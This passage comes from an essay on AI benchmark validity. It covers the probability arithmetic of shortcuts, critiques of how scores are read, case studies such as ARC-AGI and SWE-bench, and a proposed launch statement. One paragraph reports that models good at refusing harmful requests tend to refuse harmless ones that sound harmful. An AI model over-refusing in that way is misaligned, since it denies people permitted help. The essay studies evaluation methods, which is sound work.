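Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have the ability, and 90 of those pass. If *f*, the share of systems without the ability that pass, is 5%, then 45 of the other 900 also pass, and a pass raises the probability that a system has the ability from 10% to 67%. If researchers then discover a shortcut that lets 60% of the systems without the ability pass, 540 of them pass along with the same 90, and a pass raises the probability to only 14%.

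Someone who was impressed when a model passed a test should be much less impressed after learning that a shortcut could produce the pass. The test was worse than it looked, though the model and the standard for having the ability haven't changed. The HANS sentences exposed this weakness in MNLI by showing directly that BERT was relying on overlapping words.

The change isn't justified if the only sign of a shortcut is that a model passed, because the 67% already allows for undeserved passes. Anyone who raises the 5% to 60% because the model passed has assumed that it lacks the ability and adjusted the test to fit that assumption.

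A pass can still justify some suspicion of the test. Suppose we think at launch that there is a 20% chance that the test has the 60% shortcut. When a model passes, that probability rises to 54%. But the probability that the model has the ability also rises, from 10% to 38%. As long as able systems pass more often than others, a pass can't be evidence against the ability. And anyone who had that 20% doubt should have said at launch that a pass would raise the probability of the ability to 38%, not 67%.

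People can also disagree in good faith after a model passes a test. If the test has no shortcut, someone who thought that only one system in a hundred had the ability should go from 1% to about 15% confidence that this model has it. That person will sound stubborn to someone who has gone from 10% to 67%.

The same arithmetic applies to necessity claims. On the original numbers, a system that fails has a 1.2% chance of having the ability. If an awkward harness lets just 20% of able systems pass, that chance rises to 8.6%, only slightly below the initial 10%. People who cite low scores therefore have to check the harness as carefully as people who cite high scores have to check for shortcuts.

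### Schmon on tests and the systems that take them

Schmon argues that a benchmark's validity depends on the system being tested. In the example, this means each kind of system has its own pass rates. Hardly anyone passes a medical licensing exam without being able to reason about patients, but a model that has read every practice question might. Schmon attributes the difference to *optimisation history*, meaning what the developers trained and tuned the system to do. The same 90% score can therefore support a claim about one system but not about another.

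This account explains well what went wrong with chess, where the claim had been sound for people. Applied strictly, though, it would mean that no old test is valid for a new model, because every new model has a new history, and critics could always refuse credit on that ground. Some validation has to carry over between similar systems, but it is hard to say which similarities matter. Schmon wants benchmark papers to state such assumptions.

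He also argues that saturation is evidence about a test's validity, not just a sign that the field needs a harder test. His examples are MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The rise from 20% to 54% shows how this can work. But a test also saturates when models have mastered the subject, which Akhtar and colleagues count as the good outcome, so we need evidence beyond the high scores to tell mastery from a flaw in the test. For example, models did well on MNLI but failed HANS, whereas after doing well on FrontierMath they solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

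### Paul on rankings and abilities

Paul thinks that reporting "95% on Benchmark X" conflates two claims. The first is that a method is better than its rivals, which requires only that the test rank them consistently. The second is that a model has an ability, which requires that its performance carry over to problems unlike the test. He therefore predicts that the ranking should hold if someone changes the test but keeps its structure, and that scores should collapse if the structure changes.

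His evidence for the ranking half of the claim is that models kept nearly the same order on 264,761 reworded questions. The correlation τ, which is the share of model pairs that stay in order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. For the other half, he cites scores that fall from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3.

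Other researchers have found much the same about rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks for 34 models, and the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. However, pass-or-fail scoring can hide differences between the best models. Many tests of AI agents award a pass for matching a reference solution, so a model that far outdoes the reference gets the same mark as one that only just matches it. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examined benchmarks that record how good each result was, and found that between 4% and 71% of runs beat the reference. When the researchers rescored the runs as pass or fail, tests that had separated the leading models no longer did.

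It is also doubtful that leaderboards rank *methods*. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, had already distinguished comparing algorithms under controlled conditions from assessing a finished model. A ranking holds up when distortions affect every model alike, but it may not if one developer's model has seen more of the test than another's. *Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems* makes the related point that a gap in scores mixes the effect of the algorithm with those of the workload and the hardware, and only a suitably varied set of experiments can separate them. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a comparison that does rank methods, in which researchers took six algorithms that had improved scores on ImageNet, trained them afresh on a different collection of images, and got similar gains. Companies' models differ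 in data, computing power and harness, so a buyer can learn from a leaderboard which product did best but not which idea made it better.

A lower score on a second test shows that the first score was inflated only if the second test is no harder and no more faulty. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of its public tasks were broken, which could account for the whole 16-point drop.

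The fall to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 has more causes still. Unlike the grid puzzles, that test squares a model's efficiency when scoring it and requires exploration. The official harness also limited the models' scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and had them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. Their harness supplies much human advice about how to investigate a game, so the 99% isn't all the models' own work, but 0.37% was evidently far below what the models could do. Faisal reports that by December the winner of ARC Prize's offline contest had reached 72.56% on private games.

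The fall counts against treating a high ARC-AGI-2 score as proof of general fluid intelligence, but it doesn't show that the models hadn't solved the puzzles. To test Paul's prediction, someone also has to decide which changes "alter the structure" before seeing the scores. Otherwise any collapse could be counted as confirmation, and any score that held up could be explained by saying the structure hadn't changed.

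He also reports that two models that both scored 100% differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to rewording. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found a strong tendency the other way, with questions that are easy for a model staying easy when reworded. Both findings can be true, since a strong overall tendency allows exceptions. A high score is therefore some evidence of an ability that survives rewording, but any particular model still needs checking.

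### How practising for a test changes its meaning

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* lists this among the standard complaints about benchmarks, along with the charge that researchers build models that exploit quirks in the data. Without cheating, developers can train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, generate thousands of problems in the style of the test, or adjust the harness until the score rises. Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun the games on which their first scored below 80, and kept the better result. They describe this openly, and it is sensible if the aim is to win games, but it makes the total higher than either model's own.

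In the example, 5% of systems without the ability passed at launch, when nobody had prepared for the test. Suppose that after two years of preparation, 30% of such systems can pass. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the ability to 25% instead of 67%, even though the questions are the same. A claim about what a score means can therefore be correct at launch and wrong by the time a model reaches that score.

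In the extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation itself released a program that, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made. The foundation therefore keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard.

Competition doesn't always spoil a test, though. Models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but the newer and more accurate ones lost less than the old ones. They should have lost more if years of competition had mainly taught the field the quirks of the original photographs. Practising for a test can also produce real ability, as it does in people. The foundation points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a harness that outsiders wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's models. An apparent trick for passing one test may turn out to be useful for nearly everything, and researchers can find out by trying the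 model on something it hasn't practised.

### Four tests of a fair revision

The arithmetic suggests what to ask of someone who reads a score differently after a model has reached it.

1. Is there evidence of a shortcut, a leak or a faulty question apart from the high score? This is what justifies moving from 67% to 14%.
2. Would the same standard apply to people and to earlier systems? If a method disqualifies a machine, it should disqualify a person who uses it. If a harness makes a high score suspect, the low scores from other harnesses need the same scrutiny.
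3. Did anyone state the doubt before the result? A doubt that someone recorded at launch can't be an excuse for the outcome.
4. Did the critic name the new criterion before machines met it, and give a reason to think it requires the ability? Any system fails at something, so a critic who goes looking for a failure afterwards will always find one.

The first question matters most because it bears on whether the new reading is true. The third is more about whether to trust the person offering it, since someone who never hedged can still be right.

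The fourth needs an independent evaluator as well as a date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes that a definition of AGI should let competent independent evaluators settle whether a system has met it, and should resist control by anyone with a stake in the verdict. These are sensible requirements for any criterion that replaces a broken one.

### How the cases fare

OpenAI had good grounds for retiring SWE-bench Verified. Anyone can read the faulty tests it quoted, and it had warned of contamination 18 months earlier. But it handled the replacement badly, recommending SWE-bench Pro before checking it to the same standard. The later reading of MMLU also rests on evidence that anyone can inspect, because the faults are in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam hardly needed a new reading, because its makers had published its main limits before any model scored well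 on it.

The Winograd retrospective is a closer case. The people who proposed the challenge reached a sound conclusion, since there was independent evidence of shortcuts. But the early warnings came from Hofstadter and Hovy, so the proposers get no credit for foresight.

People gave both good and bad reasons for changing their reading of chess. "It only searches" fails the second question, for the reason McDermott gave about brains. "It can do nothing else" passes, because we would say the same of a person who could only play chess. Hofstadter moved to music before the deadline in the fourth question, but he gave no argument that composing requires what chess turned out not to require.

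Before GPT-4.5 beat real people at the Turing test, Jones and Bergen had said that the test measures social manner. But they said so after interrogators had failed to tell an earlier model from a person in their two-party version. Their reading still holds because giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate without making it any more capable.

The ARC-AGI tests are the hardest to judge. The same people included the doubts in the 2019 paper and left them out of the 2024 publicity. They did give models credit for succeeding. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Evidence that models practised on similar puzzles justifies discounting the later high scores on the grid puzzles somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

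ARC Prize had better grounds for refusing to call Astra AGI than its own post gave. While ARC-AGI-2 scores were still climbing, The Decoder reported that Chollet considered solving ARC a necessary step towards AGI, not AGI itself. He set out his replacement criterion, that AGI arrives when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, before any system met it. The criterion is weaker on who can judge whether it has been met. Outsiders can show that such a task exists by producing one, but nobody can certify that none is left, and the foundation's work consists of looking for more. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, but it hasn't yet announced what a high score on them would mean.

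Some of the scepticism about Astra fails the second question. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that The Next Web had itself printed the comparison. But the headline goes too far, because Astra was far ahead of Sol whenever the two used the same harness.

On FrontierMath, opinion mostly shifted in AI's favour, which the goalpost theory doesn't predict. The hardest case to judge is Epoch AI's removal of two problems that AI had solved, for a reason that wasn't among the caveats it had published in advance. The contributor of one of them, the hypergraph problem, had called it only "moderately interesting" from the start, so removing it isn't clearly ad hoc.

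With rule-out tests, the company interpreting the score has the opposite incentive, because it would rather not find that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's February change has a weak claim to legitimacy, because nobody had said beforehand what a score above 0.6 would lead to, and Anthropic, which was bound by the threshold, also chose its replacement. The July change had an independent reason, since it answered a criticism METR had made in May. It is uncertain whether that change came before models met its threshold, because METR thought mid-July models might already have done so.

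## What an honest launch claim would say

A changed interpretation of a benchmark's scores is much easier to judge if the test's makers wrote down their doubts, and what would change their minds, before any model did well. Most benchmark papers record little of this.

### What benchmark papers leave out

*Measuring what matters*, a review led by Andrew Bean, is the largest check of what benchmark makers usually report. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them down to 522. Finally, 29 specialists read those, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each.

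| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

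These figures are approximate. 46 of the papers were read by two specialists, whose agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The top figure also needs careful reading. The project's summary of *Measuring what matters* says that roughly half of the benchmarks lack "clear, uncontested definitions", which doesn't mean that half have no definition. Nearly four papers in five defined their construct, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. So only about four papers in ten gave a definition that most researchers would accept.

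The 53.4% is a generous count, because the reviewers accepted quite weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that institutes and companies released themselves, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, which attracted some of the loudest claims.

### Whether the names match the scores

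A paper can define reasoning carefully and still introduce a benchmark that measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used benchmark scores to check for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a knowledge test. Psychologists have checked their tests this way since the 1950s.

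The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 groups by what their makers said they measured. They dropped eight, four because they were saturated and four because their scores mostly depended on whether a model followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

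Apart from summarisation tests, which formed a distinct group, ability tests with the same label ranked models no more similarly than tests with different labels. The difference in average correlation was 0.00, and it stayed within 0.01 of zero when the researchers analysed older and newer models separately. Whether a test was called a reasoning test or a knowledge test therefore did not help predict how it would rank models.

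Two safety tests with the same label often disagreed, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of two ability tests with the same label. The method can still detect a real distinction. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at accepting harmless ones that sounded harmful (a correlation of −0.42), as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

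Across the abilities and safety properties the researchers could compare this way, having the same format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as having the same subject label (0.275 against 0.138).

BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, shows how this can mislead people. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues found that, of the bias results in their set of benchmarks, only this score was reported at the launches of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model could therefore have looked fairer than an earlier one only because it reasoned better.

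Ability tests may still measure something despite these correlations. A model that is better at almost everything will score higher on both reasoning and knowledge tests, and the researchers did not control for this general ability. Their labels were also broad, with "reasoning" covering school arithmetic, law school puzzles and filling gaps in databases. They allowed models only a few words of output on multiple-choice tests, which may have made some reasoning tests more like recall tests.

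Neither study counted exaggerated claims directly. The first suggests that nearly half of launch claims had no published support at the time. Some of those claims may have been true, since evidence can appear later, as it did for FrontierMath. The second suggests that even when a claim about general ability is well supported, it often goes too far if it names a particular ability.

### Three proposed remedies

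Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. It has eight parts:

1. Define the construct, including what it leaves out.
2. Keep unrelated difficulties, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Test for contamination and keep some questions private.
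6. Report uncertainty.
7. Study the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the construct.

They suggest printing the completed list as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. As an example, they apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They find the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics but want a clearer account of how it relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

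The checklist would have caught several faults in earlier benchmarks. GLUE would have had to explain why it mostly used tasks that were already available. A study of errors on MNLI should have revealed that BERT was relying on overlapping words. But OpenAI could truthfully have ticked the box for checking every question in SWE-bench Verified, because 93 developers had done so, yet at least 82 faulty tasks remained. The checklist also has no item for a human baseline, although the review counted how many papers had one.

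Freiesleben and Zezulka make the harder request that the inference from score to conclusion be written out, along with the conditions under which it holds. In their ImageNet example, one condition is that the scoring rule reflects success at the task. A program could make five guesses per photograph and got full marks if any of them matched the label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would score perfectly. But five sensible guesses for a picture of a dog in a street could score nothing if they left out the breed on the label.

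This procedure would have been most useful for chess and Winograd schemas, because writing out the condition "a machine can do this only in the way people do" makes it plainly the weakest part of both arguments. But the procedure also requires a theory of what an abstract ability is and how it relates to others before researchers can attribute it to a language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that decades of work on human cognition show how hard such a theory is to provide. Chollet's 2019 paper on ARC came closer than most to meeting this requirement.

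Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short Validity Transfer Report, which states the assumptions needed to apply their conclusions to a particular kind of system. For MMLU, this would have meant justifying the assumption that an expert-level score means the same for a model as for a doctor, despite GPT-3's uneven results. This remedy is the best suited to models that appear after launch, because under it a new kind of system is a reason to check the claim again.

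There is little sign yet that benchmark makers use any of these proposals in full. The most complete examples seem to be the proposers' own, on GSM8K and ImageNet. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) cites Freiesleben and Zezulka and says that its scores reflect "observed *performance* rather than underlying *competence*". That is a sensible limit, but it falls well short of listing conditions and testing them. Schmon's report is so recent that benchmark makers have had little chance to use it.

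Neither the checklist nor the four-step procedure includes stating in advance how makers will respond when a model succeeds, even though that is when people start to suspect them of changing the criteria for success.

### A model launch statement

Suppose the makers of the timetable test from the beginning have fixed its worst fault and renamed it Rail Journey Choice. Their launch statement might read:

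> This test measures how well a general-purpose language model chooses, from four listed railway journeys, the one that meets a traveller's needs, given a complete and correct timetable. We think this skill is a small part of planning, but we have not shown that it predicts any other part. A model that scores 90% on our 400 private questions will get roughly nine in ten new questions of this kind right, but the score does not show that it can devise a journey nobody has listed, notice missing information or buy tickets without supervision. A model that scores below 50% cannot do the task reliably in our harness, which supplies the timetable as text and allows one answer, no tools and unlimited reasoning. We will say that it lacks the skill only if its developer has also had a chance to test it in a harness of its own, with no advice about timetables, and the score is still low. In our first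 draft, always choosing the journey with the fewest changes scored 87.5%, so we rewrote the questions, and that rule now scores 26%. The best simple rule we know, choosing the earliest arrival, scores 34%, and there are probably shortcuts we have not found. Sixty ticket clerks with unlimited time averaged 97%, which is what we mean by "human level", and 200 online volunteers with two minutes a question averaged 81%. Our claims do not cover route-planning software or models trained on large numbers of questions that imitate ours. We will ask developers about such training and publish their answers. We will withdraw our claim about high scores if any model scores above 45% after we delete the traveller's needs from the questions, or if models that score above 90% here average less than 75% on our unpublished bus and ferry questions. We will stop calling the skill part of planning if this test's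 ranking of models matches a general-knowledge quiz's ranking as closely as it matches that of our hospital rota test. When a model first reaches 90%, we will run these checks and publish the results within 60 days. If the claim holds, we will say: "This model chooses between listed rail journeys better than hurried volunteers and less well than ticket clerks." We may release a harder test, but we will not use it to deny that the model has this skill.

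The cut-offs are partly arbitrary, and another team might reasonably choose 40% or 50% instead of 45%. But a team that picks its number after seeing the results can pick the one that suits it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a benchmark must specify the conditions that would reveal an ability's absence. Deleting the traveller's needs is a fairly direct test of this kind, since a model that still does well can't be choosing the journey that meets them.

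The comparison with a general-knowledge quiz applies Desai and colleagues' method to a single word, "planning". If the test fails this check, its makers can keep their claim about timetables and drop only the claim about planning.

The statement excludes route planners because they would score 100% by searching the timetable, much as Deep Blue won by searching positions, and that score wouldn't show that they could organise a hospital. Excluding models that had practised on imitation questions is harder to defend, because practice can produce real skill. The makers claim only that their evidence doesn't cover such models, and the bus and ferry questions would help to extend the evidence to them.

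They make no claim about unsupervised ticket buying because that would need evidence from several studies, and such evidence is easy to combine wrongly. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of one study in which higher-scoring systems write legal drafts with fewer defects, and another in which lawyers' review removes a certain share of defects. Multiplying the two results works only if both studies apply to the same kinds of drafts and lawyers catch the same share of defects whichever system wrote them. A better system might make subtler mistakes that lawyers miss. The same problem arises when researchers combine results from incompatible prompts or settings, which is why the statement describes its harness.

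### Why makers may not want to write one

A test called Rail Journey Choice would probably get less press than one called the General Planning Exam. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. They describe ability tests as part of companies' marketing, which helps attract customers and investors, and find that competition for high scores discourages self-criticism. Test builders also want their tests used, and a company has more reason to report a score for reasoning than one for choosing trains.

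A benchmark can be widely adopted even if its launch claim is modest. GPQA offered its questions mainly for research on oversight, and companies put the scores in their launch tables anyway. FrontierMath attracted wide attention with what was mostly a progress claim. But both tests became famous, and we don't hear about the careful ones that nobody adopted. GPQA may also have spread partly because companies attached a grander claim to it than the paper did. I think modest claims do make a benchmark less likely to be adopted, mainly when its makers lack a famous name or a rich sponsor.

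Nobody can foresee every shortcut. Eriksson and colleagues describe one that a careful maker could easily have missed. A model identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learnt to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

Makers can still promise a check without knowing what it will find. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports on CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published research from its code and data. Its makers say that threats to validity are "difficult to anticipate during construction". Once scores saturated, they released a corrected version and another with tasks from outside the original range. Those are the right checks, and the makers could have promised both at launch. Deleting the traveller's needs would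 expose any shortcut that ignores them, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. It would not expose a shortcut that uses the needs superficially, for example by matching the word "early" to the first train. The bus and ferry questions might not expose it either, so passing the checks would strengthen the claim without proving it.

The objection that a name outweighs any caveat is right, as Humanity's Last Exam showed. The remedy is to treat the name as part of the claim and choose one the paper can support. Using only the initials, as that exam's makers now do, helps less, because people will keep asking what they stand for. The name "SWE-bench" roughly describes what is in the test, and the test still became one of the most cited for programming.

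A launch statement can't stop a company from printing a GPQA result under the heading "graduate level reasoning", but it gives journalists and rivals a sentence to quote in reply. Benchmark makers who keep their questions private can do more, because a company needs their cooperation to get an official score. The makers could require the company to print the harness and the approved one-sentence interpretation next to the score. This wouldn't cover results that companies obtain themselves on public questions, and makers who depend on a company's money would find it hard to insist.

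### What others could require

Conferences are the easiest place to start. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, renamed its track for data sets and benchmarks in 2026 and now treats evaluation itself as a subject of scientific study. Its reviewing guidelines have separate suggestions for papers on evaluation. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, said in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026) that the conference would flag any data set submitted without certain machine-readable information about responsible use. It could flag a missing launch statement in the same way.

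Reviewers can easily check that a paper states a withdrawal condition, but it is harder to judge whether the condition is strict enough. The specialists in Bean's review often disagreed about what a paper had done, even with a shared set of questions, and reviewers would probably disagree at least as much about strictness. I would have them check only that the condition is specific enough for someone else to test. Even this check would not apply to OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified or ARC Prize's home page, because nobody submits those to a conference.

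Funders can influence some of these projects before the test even has a name. They could pay for the human baseline, which two-thirds of the papers in the review lacked. They could also hold back part of the grant until the makers have run the checks they promised to run once a model scores 90%, because makers have often moved on to the next test by the time one saturates. A funder that also builds models should have to let the makers publicly name it as a funder, which OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath did not allow without permission.

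Comparing a new test with existing ones needn't take much computing either. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips, but they have published all their results, so a small team could run its new test on a few of the same models and see which of the 56 benchmarks it most resembles.

Companies could do the most, because they write the tables that people see. They could label each score with the name of the test instead of an ability, state the harness, and say whether they had looked for test questions in the training data. In a 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on overlap between test and training data. Akhtar and colleagues recommend requiring measures of uncertainty and of how closely the top scores are bunched, not just the highest score. None of this would be expensive, but a company that did it alone would have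 a less impressive table than its competitors.

A common rule would therefore work better than goodwill, and regulators have their own reasons to want one. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that even a sound interpretation of a score doesn't by itself justify a decision based on it. The rule for acting on the score must also serve its purpose, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. Akhtar and colleagues warn that official lists of benchmarks can't keep up with saturation, and that a saturated test with known flaws can make a question about a model's abilities look settled when it isn't. A regulator could reduce that risk by accepting a score only while the test's makers still stand by their published claim.
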